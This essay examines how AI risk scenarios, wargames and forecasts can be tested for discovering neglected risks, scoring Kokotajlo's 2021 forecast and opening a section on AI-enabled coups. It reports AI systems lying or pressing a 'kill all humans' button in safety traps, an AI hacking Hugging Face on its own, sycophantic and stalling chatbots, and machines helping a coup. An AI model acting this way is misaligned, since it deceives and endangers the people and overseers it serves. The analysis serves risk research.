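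The designers also chose in advance what kinds of findings to collect: key issues, capabilities that players wished they had, and "playbooks", or prepared plans. Notetakers recorded these capabilities even when the discussion only implied them. An exercise designed this way will nearly always lead to the conclusion that the government needs more capabilities and better plans.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, as one would expect after a simulated pandemic. Their debate over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the particular groups likely to misuse them is more informative.

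*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 at a time, played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In turn two, an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. The embarrassment of acting against a company that the state had funded was built into the scenario. But the officials also debated whether they were facing a national crisis at all, because they had no agreed threshold for one. That probably reflects a gap in their real governments' plans.

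These exercises all started from known dangers. Smith and colleagues chose rogue AI partly because experts regularly discussed it as a security risk, and the European exercises drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Such exercises can show where the response to a known risk would fail, but they would uncover a new risk only by accident.

### Telling the players from the rules

RAND kept each scenario roughly the same and changed the players. Differences between runs therefore probably come from the players, but results that recur could come from either the players or the scenario. To find out which, designers need to change the rules and check whether the same results recur. For instance, half the groups in Robot Insurgency could learn in turn one that a rogue AI is responsible for the attack. If those groups still ask for better ways to identify attackers, the finding doesn't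 depend on the designers having hidden the attacker's identity.

The AI Futures Project has varied the premises of its games, though not as a controlled test. In one game, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect it to be. The humans won easily because they paused AI development. In another, the Chinese government was the unusually worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. One player attributed this to China having less computing power and nothing to offer an American government that didn't want a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. With only one game of each kind, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from China's position and how much from the way people played it.

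Four runs aren't many either. If only half of all possible groups would react in a certain way, four groups in a row would all do so about 6% of the time. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This probably improved the meetings, but it means the later runs were not independent of the earlier ones.

Two facilitators could rule separately on the same written moves to measure the facilitator's influence. If one decides that a Chinese hack succeeds and the other decides that it fails, the rest of the game depends on who runs it.

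With little extra work, the designers could write down what they expect to happen before the first game, and the players could do the same after reading the rules. If the designers expect a race in nine games out of ten and a race happens, they have learned little. A result that nobody predicted is more likely to be a discovery, but it could still come from a quirk of the rules, so the designers would also need to vary the rules.

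### Who plays, for how long, and what gets published

RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and people recommended by invitees or its own experts. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts filled the rest. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Their hesitations are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do, even if they reasoned well.

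The purpose of an exercise also affects who comes. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day Pentagon event to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defense. It brought together 14 executives from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Companies that sell AI have little reason to use such an event to look for the dangers of adopting it.

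Games that cover a short period favor sudden dangers. A week passes between the two turns of Robot Insurgency, and according to one player, the AI Futures Project's game starts about nine months before superintelligence. Neither game could show a problem that takes decades to build up. Adler also points out that a person playing a superintelligence can't think of the plans that a superintelligence would. The facilitator can let the AI fail where a real one would succeed, or rule that it succeeds by some method nobody in the room can describe.

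Outsiders can check little of what happens in most games. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift cover 20 runs in total and summarize what groups discussed, without a full log. The Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends immediate government action on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

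The AI Futures Project has also published little about how its game works. When it advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an interested reader complained of finding "precious little mechanical information". The online version could fix this, because a computer could log every move and change one rule at a time. The project hopes that millions of people will eventually play, possibly with language models as the other characters. If so, the designers would have to work out how much of each result came from the models' own tendencies.

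## Listing the risks in a scenario and testing whether the list is wider

A finished scenario can run to dozens of pages, and two readers may disagree about which risks it raised. To find out whether any of the risks are new, someone has to list them one by one and compare each with earlier work.

### From story to list

One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Mark every harm in the text, and every question that the story raises without answering.
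2. Take out the names and dates.
3. Write down the mechanism: who does what, why they do it, and how it leads to harm.
4. Search for the earliest dated source that describes this mechanism.
5. Decide whether the entry is a discovery, a sharpening or a dramatization.

In *AI 2027*, for example, China waits for a better model before stealing one. The theft is the harm to mark, and the scenario leaves open what the company should conclude from the months without a theft. Without names and dates, the entry might read "A state that expects only one chance to steal an AI model will wait until the model is worth more." The state waits because a theft prompts the victim to tighten security, so a quiet period is poor evidence of good security.

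The search has to go beyond writing about AI. Attackers have long had to decide when to use a secret weakness in an opponent's computers, since using it may reveal it. *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically and shows that an attacker whose method probably won't survive its first use should save it until the stakes are high. The general idea is at least 11 years older than the scenario, so it isn't a discovery. The scenario adds a target that becomes more valuable every few months, so its version looks like a sharpening. If someone had already applied the idea to AI models in the same way, it would be a dramatization.

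Whether a risk counts as new depends heavily on how much detail is left in its entry after the second and third steps. An entry that says only that someone might steal an AI model will always count as old, while one that keeps every plot detail will nearly always count as new because nobody has written that exact story before. A useful test is whether the remedy for the older risk would also deal with this one. For example, better security works against both hasty and patient thieves, but only the patient thief gives a company a reason to keep testing its defenses when it has seen no attacks.

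Two people should mark the text separately and compare their results before anyone starts searching, because what counts as a harm is partly a matter of opinion. Barnett and colleagues did something similar when choosing papers for their review of scenario research. Two of them screened abstracts in batches of 50 until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, and then one person screened the remaining 355. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People marking risks in a story will probably agree less than those two screeners did.

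### Estimating what two teams both missed

Two separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many risks neither team noticed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, they infer that the first batch was about half of the population.

Suppose one team lists n1 risks, another lists n2, and m risks are on both lists. The first team then found m / n2 of the second team's risks. If it found about the same share of all N risks, then n1 / N ≈ m / n2, so N is about n1 × n2 / m.

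If the first team lists 20 risks, the second lists 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the first team found two-thirds of the second team's risks. Its 20 risks are therefore probably about two-thirds of all the risks, so the total is about 30. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so they both missed about five. The formula doesn't identify which risks they missed.

Software engineers have applied this method to inspections since 1992 (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). Several inspectors read the same document separately and list the defects they find. The overlap between their lists helps the team decide whether the document needs another inspection. Another inspection is often needed. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which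 inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to help with this decision. In one of El Emam and Laitenberger's examples, inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects, but the estimated total is 24, so they think they have found 83% of the defects when they have found 67%. If their company requires at least 57%, they are right to stop either way. Someone deciding whether to have another team read a scenario could use the estimate in the same way.

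*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) checked such estimates against documents whose defects were already known. One was a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 defects. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA, and the researchers ran the formulas on every possible group of two inspectors, three inspectors and so on. The estimates were usually too low, especially for small groups, and the researchers advised against using the method with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best formulas had a median error between 5% and 16%.

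Those formulas allow for some defects being harder to find than others. The simplest version for four inspectors takes the number of different defects found and adds three-quarters of the number that only one inspector found. For example, if four teams reading a scenario list 40 different risks, and 16 of these are on only one list, the estimated total is 40 + 12 = 52. A large number of risks that only one team noticed suggests that there are more to find.

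El Emam and Laitenberger were more hopeful about using just two inspectors, though their evidence came from 48,000 simulated inspections. They recommended a correction for small samples, (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 instead of 30 in the example above. It also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common, where the simpler formula would divide by zero.

### Why similar teams make the estimate too low

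The basic formula assumes that the teams' findings are independent, meaning that a risk on one team's list is no more likely than any other risk to be on the second team's list. Teams with the same background break this assumption because they tend to notice and miss the same things.

Suppose a scenario contains 60 risks. AI safety researchers could recognize 30 of them, while the other 30 would occur only to people such as drug wholesalers or trade union officials. Two teams of AI safety researchers find 20 and 15 risks, with 10 in common, all from the first 30. The formula again gives 30, which is a good estimate of what people like them could notice but half the real total. The formula will also underestimate the total if the teams read the same forums or discuss the scenario before making their lists.

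Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions either, so its estimates are again too low. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience. Scenario researchers would find this hard to copy because they have no past scenarios whose total number of risks is known.

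Recruiting teams with different backgrounds helps, but if each team covers a different part of the subject, the estimate will be too high. Economists might list 20 risks and military analysts 15, with only two in common. The formula would give a total of 150, mostly because the teams were looking for different things.

The estimate also depends on who decides which entries match. In the original example, a strict judge might accept only eight matches, giving a total of 37.5 with about ten risks missed. A lenient judge might accept 12, giving a total of 25 with only two missed. Biologists who mistake one animal for another face the same difficulty, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes. The usual margins of error don't help much either, because a list of 25 risks is a small sample, and *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*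 warns that these margins often perform poorly with small samples.

If two teams mark up the same scenario, the formula estimates how many risks readers could find in that text. The estimate is closer to the number of risks that this kind of writing could produce if each team writes its own scenario. Neither total is the number of serious risks from AI, even if the estimate is perfect. The formula also counts every risk equally, whether it is a minor inconvenience or human extinction.

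### Stories and the range of harms people think of

One list can be wider than another without containing anything new to experts. Someone who had thought only about privacy might read a story and add discrimination to their list, but researchers have written about algorithmic discrimination for years. Most experiments on stories and AI risks have tested whether readers' lists get wider.

In *Speculative Model Risk in Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to two groups of nine. Everyone read a description of an imaginary health product and wrote at least two examples of it going well and two of it going badly. One product estimated a person's heart rate and stress from a video of their face. The control group did only this task. Before this task, the other group read one hopeful and one harmful story about the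 product, then spent 20 minutes discussing them with AI characters who played experts.

A language model had written the stories by simulating the people involved and condensing the result into a few sentences. In one story, an AI system rates a construction worker as being at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps each day. He explains that his job is physically demanding, but the doctor trusts the system and orders unnecessary tests.

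The control group described 24 harms, of which 37.5% were privacy violations and 20.8% were reduced health or well-being. Together, these two types made up 58.3% of the control group's harms but only 19% (five of 26) of the story group's. The researchers write that the story group covered all 13 types of harm they were looking for, although their table of results lists 12. According to that table, the control group covered seven.

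The difference is large, but it depends on very few answers. Five types appeared only in the story group, and four of those appeared just once. The two people who sorted the answers into types agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.46), so sorting a few answers differently could have changed the result noticeably. The researchers report very high statistical significance, apparently because they treated thousands of resamples of the same 50 answers as independent data. They also quote several people as story readers, although their own participant table lists those people in the control group.

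The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the discussion. The story group spent longer thinking about the product, and the discussion software offered prompts such as "What could go wrong?" A fairer comparison would have given the control group the same discussion without the stories. Reading short stories that someone else prepared, as the participants did, is also very different from working out a detailed scenario over weeks or months.

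More importantly for neglected risks, Zhao and colleagues sorted every answer into an existing list of harms. This was a reasonable way to measure the range of harms. But they would have put a completely new harm in the closest existing category, so the experiment could not show whether anyone had described one.

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, describe a method in which participants write the stories themselves. They first learn what a technology can and can't do, how it is developing and what makes a good story. They then write about its future effects and may suggest ways to prevent the harms they describe. The researchers sort the effects into themes and count how often each appears. They warn that biased instructions will produce equally biased stories, so a briefing that focuses on disinformation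 will probably lead to many stories about it.

The same three researchers have used the method in two larger studies. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), 119 people, including news consumers, technology developers and content creators, wrote about generative AI and the news. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans wrote about personalized chatbots. Neither study had a comparison group that listed risks without writing a story, so they can't show that writing stories made the lists wider. They show that researchers can collect stories from over a hundred people outside the usual expert circles, which would also help with teams whose members all miss the same things.

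### Premortems and the 30% figure

A premortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. Writing a future history is similar, because the writer also has to assume that an event has happened and work out how it fits with everything else.

People usually support the premortem by citing the experiments in *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. In a premortem, people look back from a later date and treat the outcome as certain, and the experiments tested these two things separately. Looking back made little difference to people's explanations, but certainty had a strong effect. When the outcome was certain, people wrote longer explanations, and more of their reasons were particular events rather than general conditions. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people chose, rather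 than just making them spend more time on it.

Gary Klein, the psychologist who developed the premortem, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that this research found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Many articles and presentations have since repeated the figure. But Mitchell, Russo and Pennington studied the length and type of people's explanations, not whether the reasons were correct. At most, the 30% describes how many more reasons people gave, and the extra reasons may or may not have been correct.

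The finding about particular events may be more useful to scenario writers. "The company neglected security" is hard to investigate, but "the company gave a contractor access during a rushed move to a new data center" suggests whom to ask and what to check.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others used methods such as criticizing the plan or listing its pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. That could help an overconfident organization, but people can lose confidence in a plan without identifying any new risk, and the plan may have been good. Imagining an outcome can also distort estimates of how likely it is.

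### Asking experts whether the risks are new

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, did ask experts about novelty, but they used a Futures Wheel instead of stories. A Futures Wheel is a diagram with a technology in the middle. Participants write down what would happen if people adopted the technology, then what each of those consequences would lead to, and then repeat the step once more. Like a scenario, this traces chains of events, but it doesn't require dates or one consistent world.

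The researchers chose four products: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers. They recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople to fill in wheels individually. Of these, 48 worked without AI and 36 could ask it for suggestions. The researchers also gave six AI agents different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic, and had them fill in wheels. They ran this process 30 times for each product.

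Without AI, the experts listed between 7 and 17 different risks per product. With AI they listed 23 to 32, similar to the 27 to 47 that the AI agents listed on their own. AI made less difference to the laypeople, who listed 14 to 20 risks without it and 13 to 23 with it.

The length of a list can be misleading, though, because the AI agents repeated themselves. A published list of 31 griefbot risks has one entry about overwhelming demand on mental health systems, another about demand for new therapies and a third about systems overburdened by people who depend on AI. Another language model was supposed to remove duplicates, but in one run that the researchers examined, it only cut the list from 27 risks to 25. Anyone who wrote down the mechanism behind each entry would probably have merged several more.

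The researchers measured novelty by asking 170 experts to rate the AI agents' risks and another 120 to rate the humans' risks, without telling them where the risks came from. On a five-point scale, average novelty for the agents' risks ranged from 2.64 for the chatbot companion to 2.99 for the griefbot. The humans' risks mostly scored between 1 and 2.3. Different people rated the two sets, so differences between the raters could explain some of the gap. Even the highest average was just below the neutral midpoint, so experts did not, on the whole, consider the agents' risks new.

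An average is a poor measure of discovery, however. A list with 30 familiar risks and one that nobody had considered would get a low average, but it would be more valuable than a list of 31 mildly unusual ones. To find neglected risks, it would be better to look at the highest-rated entries and search for earlier sources on each.

Seven leading specialists were interviewed and reviewed the agents' risks for every product except the chatbot companion. One said that a few of the risks were things they had "never thought about in this way", which is at least some evidence that the agents found risks that were new to an expert. The specialists added 19 risks they thought were missing. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever hear about it. The specialists also pointed out that many children could grieve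 at once if the company stopped supporting the toy.

These additions are much more specific than most of the agents' entries, such as "Social fragmentation undermines collective action", but they may not be new to everyone. A lawyer who rates a griefbot risk as novel may never have read anything about bereavement, so a high novelty rating is a reason to search for earlier sources but can't replace the search.

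None of these studies compared writing a detailed, dated scenario with spending the same time on another method. Researchers could randomly assign AI policy specialists to spend two days either writing scenarios or making ordinary lists of risks. They would then reduce the scenarios to lists, remove the names and dates, and mix all the entries together. Other specialists would mark the risks they had never come across, and someone would search for earlier sources on those risks. With 40 participants, this would take 80 working days of their time plus the time for checking, far less than the AI Futures Project spent on *AI 2040*.

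## Scoring the 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like"

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that, but a few scenarios are now old enough to compare with what happened. The most useful is *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Unlike the stories that Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano wrote that year, it has dates, so readers can tell when it is wrong. Most people who have scored it looked at how well Kokotajlo predicted the technology. He did better at that than at finding neglected risks.

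### The story, year by year

In the essay's 2022, the big AI companies have models much better than GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that was state of the art when Kokotajlo wrote. Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic. Programmers start building "bureaucracies", which split a job among many calls to a model so that one part can shop and another can build a website, but few of them are useful yet.

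"What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that the hype will be "insane" by 2023. In its scenario, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and their revenue covers that cost in about a year. Investors pour money into apps that mostly don't work. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030.

In the forecast's 2024, companies refine their models instead of training much bigger ones, and the excitement fades. The chip shortage eases while the US and China use export controls and tariffs to fight over chips. AI systems make dumb mistakes rather than cunning ones. Governments, political campaigns and technology companies all use AI to change people's opinions.

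"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that in 2025 AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. Safety researchers would try to catch AI systems being treacherous and get confusing results.

"What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that AI assistants will finally work in 2026 and that hundreds of millions of people will regularly talk to chatbots. In its scenario, AI sets off a stock market frenzy, but the world economy grows no faster than before. The scenario also has the internet split into ideological territories and chatbots complaining that the system is rigged.

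### How accurate it was

The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a forum post from February 2025. It identifies 35 predictions in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and gives each one 0 points if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
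| Partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. It also gives an average score of 1.43, but the corrected counts give (19 × 2 + 9) / 35, or about 1.34. Neither error matters much. The share of predictions that were clearly right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, about what one would expect as the predictions looked further ahead.

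The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every prediction that scored 0 had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear errors were all fairly bold claims. One of the most impressive hits was the amount of computation used in 2024's largest training run, about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.

These grades are rough. One person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The prediction "The hype is building" counts as much as one about the size of a training run. The grader also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, score the predictions for 2022 and 2023. Its scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 points on average, on a scale that only goes up to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which explains some of the gap, but a second human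 grader might well disagree too.

The grader also had the impression from skimming the list that Kokotajlo's technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society, though nobody has counted. If true, this matters here because most of the essay's warnings are about society.

There is no similar count for 2025 and 2026, but Collier (2026) went through those chapters with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. AI assistants arrived when he had predicted, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research problems instead of the games he had expected, such as Diplomacy. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, though only against people who didn't know it was an AI.

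Kokotajlo also expected assistants to keep people company by playing video games with them. He now thinks he should have done a rough calculation first, because processing video is expensive and the feature wouldn't bring in much money. Long games also turned out to be hard for general-purpose models. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Claude model first finished *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 children's game, in May 2026, and needed about 112,000 steps.

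It's also unclear how much of the essay's accuracy came from writing a story. Thane (2025), a commenter on the essay, asked whether a sufficiently well-informed person in 2021 would have found it a bit boring. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that it seemed about right. He may have done well mainly because he was paying attention to language models when few others were.

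### Propaganda and a divided internet

In the essay, Russia and others use language models to produce far more propaganda for the same money. Political campaigns train models on polling data to find content that moves people toward a chosen opinion. One platform adjusts its newsfeed to make users less likely to write something in the next 48 hours that it would have to censor.

"What 2026 Looks Like" predicts that by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin will each control a territory of the internet, and that most people will stay in one. In the scenario, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version with its own email, social network and payment system. Western politics is so gridlocked that people call it a miracle the US isn't in a civil war.

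Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", as there was less AI propaganda than he had feared. The internet did become somewhat more divided as Elon Musk bought Twitter, Donald Trump started Truth Social, and Bluesky offered an alternative to Twitter. In early 2025 Kokotajlo half-joked that this might mean his forecast was on track, but by the time of the interview he counted it as a failure, partly because plenty of left-wing people still use Twitter. Collier raised a more serious problem with the forecast. AI drives the split in the essay, but the real split happened without AI driving it.

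He explains that in 2021 many technology companies were openly on the left and moderated their platforms accordingly. He assumed that this would continue and that AI would make the moderation more effective. Then being on the left became uncool, and some of the companies switched sides and supported Trump. He had extended a political trend much as he would a trend in computing power, but political fashions can reverse within a few years.

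The concern may still be valid, because nobody has shown that the techniques don't work. Kokotajlo says the real effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. But a visible split and a sharp increase in censorship would be hard to miss, so it seems fair to mark those predictions as wrong and leave the hidden influence ungraded.

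The concern predated the essay, which cites a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for the point about cheap propaganda. Kokotajlo (2020) had described much of the rest nine months earlier in *Persuasion Tools*. In that post, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, he predicted a world with "fewer, more powerful ideologies", because the biggest ones will have the most money and data for building persuasion tools. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would be more important than AI alignment, and noted that many people were already worried about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms.

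The essay adds one mechanism to the older idea. Small organizations can't afford to build their own AI, so they use Google's and accept its censorship. This is a modest refinement, and the rest is mostly dramatization.

The 2020 post was also closer to what happened. In it, Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve slowly, defenses to improve too, and public reasoning to get worse, but not massively. In the 2021 story, AI propaganda improves "surprisingly fast" and paralyzes governments. He may have changed his mind in between, or writing a story may have pulled him toward a more eventful future than his analysis supported.

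### Chatbots that nudge opinions

In the essay, companies train chatbots partly on whether they persuade users to hold "better views". Kokotajlo also raised this concern in *Persuasion Tools*, where he imagined companies retraining popular chatbots to convince people that certain governments are good or certain conspiracy theories false.

Kokotajlo doesn't think companies are doing this, and notes that no whistleblower has reported it. It would also be difficult, because a company would have to measure whether each user's opinions had changed and use the result as a training signal. Collier adds that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers to many controversial questions, and that xAI has had limited success in making its chatbot, Grok, differ from the rest.

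However, similar answers from different chatbots are weak evidence that companies haven't tilted them. Kokotajlo argues that a competent company would give its chatbot a tilt too slight for anyone to notice in a single reply. To detect it, researchers would have to spend months following people who use different chatbots and see whether their opinions diverge.

There is better evidence that companies train chatbots to keep people using them. Someone at OpenAI told Kokotajlo that this is basically what the product teams do with ChatGPT, though this is one person's opinion, reported secondhand. ChatGPT has also had a well-known problem with sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The essay includes a minor example, in which a company in 2024 rewards its chatbot for long conversations and the chatbot starts stalling. But Kokotajlo presented this as the sort of silly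 mistake that companies would quickly fix, and his serious warnings were about politics.

### Tests for treacherous AI

In the 2025 chapter, safety researchers set traps in which AI systems appear to benefit from treachery. Some systems press a button to "kill all humans" or lie about how dangerous a proposed design is. Hardly anyone is shocked, because the same systems refuse to press the button, or say that Islam is true, when the setup changes slightly.

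Kokotajlo told Collier that the Islam example was his control group. If people can get an AI to argue for almost anything, its willingness to press a button may not mean much. He later tried it on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded after a lot of coaxing.

This part of the essay holds up well. Collier says that researchers ran many such tests in 2025 and that people argued about what the results meant. Nick Bostrom had already warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. The essay adds that tests could produce plenty of alarming behavior and still not settle anything. As a remedy, it suggests putting the same effort into getting the model to do something strange but harmless, then comparing the results.

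Since then, evidence has also come from outside staged tests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* discusses a case in which AI took offensive action on its own against a real company that hosts AI models. This case is much harder to dismiss than a test with a pretend button, but it doesn't prove treachery, because an AI could break into a company's systems while recklessly pursuing a task somebody gave it.

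### What chatbots say about their feelings

The essay's most original section is about chatbot "class consciousness", a joking reference to Marx's term for workers' awareness of their shared position. In the scenario, users ask chatbots millions of times a day what it is like to be a chatbot. Inconsistent answers embarrass the company, so it trains its chatbot to tell one story. Flat denials are boring, and users get around them by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain. Chatbots therefore end up saying that some things hurt them, that the status quo is unjust and that they would like to live in harmony with humans. Nobody can demonstrate whether any of this is true, because the training rewarded whatever answers worked best for the company.

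Kokotajlo revised this forecast in October 2023, when he expected the big companies to succeed in keeping their chatbots from discussing their own feelings because so few companies competed at the cutting edge. He later wondered whether his original forecast had been right. As he had predicted, companies' chatbots at first flatly denied having feelings, but the companies' approaches have since diverged. Anthropic has written a constitution describing the character its model Claude should have. According to Collier, the company doesn't want to make Claude deny having feelings, in case the denial is or becomes false. OpenAI presents ChatGPT more as a tool.

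The forecast was partly right about the outcome but less accurate about its cause. Collier thinks Anthropic and xAI made their choices out of conviction rather than to win customers, and Kokotajlo agrees that he probably put too much weight on the market. He expected strange chatbot conversations to go viral, but he did not expect them to enter the training data for later models and reinforce the same behavior.

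This section is also his best example of scenario writing leading to a new question. He told Collier that the question he was answering "hadn't even been asked at the time", and that he only thought to ask it when he reached that part of the story as he wrote.

It is too strong as a claim about the world. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an interviewer asks an astronaut whether the ship's computer has emotions. The astronaut says that it acts as if it does, that its makers programmed it that way to make it easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing AI systems for consciousness by talking to them, but only after cutting them off from the internet so they couldn't learn what people say about the subject.

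The essay adds an account of how user boredom, public scandals and repeated retraining would shape the chatbot's answers, without any programmer deciding in advance what it should feel. By the standard used here, this is a good sharpening. It implies that a company should avoid rewarding particular answers if it wants to learn anything from its chatbot's reports about itself.

Kokotajlo's claim about himself is harder to check. *Persuasion Tools* includes an example in which software wears down someone's "prejudice against machine consciousness" so that they will later accept an argument for machine rights. He had therefore thought about AI persuading people to believe in machine minds nine months before the essay. In that example, though, a human chooses the conclusion and the software is not talking about itself, so the later question may well have come to him only as he wrote. His account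 names the question and where in the story it came up, but he gave it from memory about five years later.

### What the story left out

The published essay leaves out the danger that worried Kokotajlo most, an AI takeover. After ChatGPT came out, he explained in a comment that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter, and that he had expected the story to reach a technological singularity between 2027 and 2029. He had found the takeover difficult and confusing to write and wanted to get the rest online first. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could say in public. The sequel had to wait until after he left in 2024.

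The omission misled people. Kokotajlo thinks that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away found the story plausible without realizing that events like these would mean advanced AI was close. His readers were already familiar with the idea of an AI takeover, so the missing chapter would have told them little that was new. But anyone who judged his concerns by the published text would have thought he was mainly worried about propaganda.

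The essay also doesn't mention AI hacking, which has become one of the most visible dangers of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, Epoch AI judged that the most capable models had so far mostly helped defenders, but it expected many more serious attacks if such abilities spread or if AI systems began attacking on their own. Kokotajlo had already described a version of this danger in *Persuasion Tools*, a computer virus that would use a language model to impersonate people and trick others into revealing secrets, but it doesn't appear in the essay.

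In a comment under the essay, Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, spent half an hour listing his own predictions for each year. For 2026, he predicted that AI would become great at using hacking tools and that cyberattacks would get bad enough to cause global turmoil. The turmoil part looks exaggerated so far, and the list has other misses, including a forecast that the best models would get only about 40% on a mathematics benchmark in 2024. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* credits him with foreseeing Musk's return to AI safety in 2023. His list is the closest thing the essay has to a control group, and it included hacking, a serious risk that the detailed story left out.

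## Tracing a concern: AI-enabled coups

One person's essay from 2021 is limited evidence about scenario writing in general. Another approach is to take a concern that researchers now treat as serious and trace where it came from. The main work on AI-enabled coups is *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, published it on April 15, 2025, 12 days after *AI 2027* came out. *AI-Enabled Coups* contains eight short scenarios, which may have uncovered the risk or only illustrated it.

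### Why a coup needs other people

Rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Armies are also reluctant to fire on their own citizens. If AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

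Plotters don't need most of the army even now. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. A general with a tenth of the troops can win by convincing everyone else that the coup has already succeeded, even if most of them privately prefer the old government. An army therefore wouldn't have to be fully automated for the danger to arise, because a minority of disloyal machines might be enough if the others did nothing.

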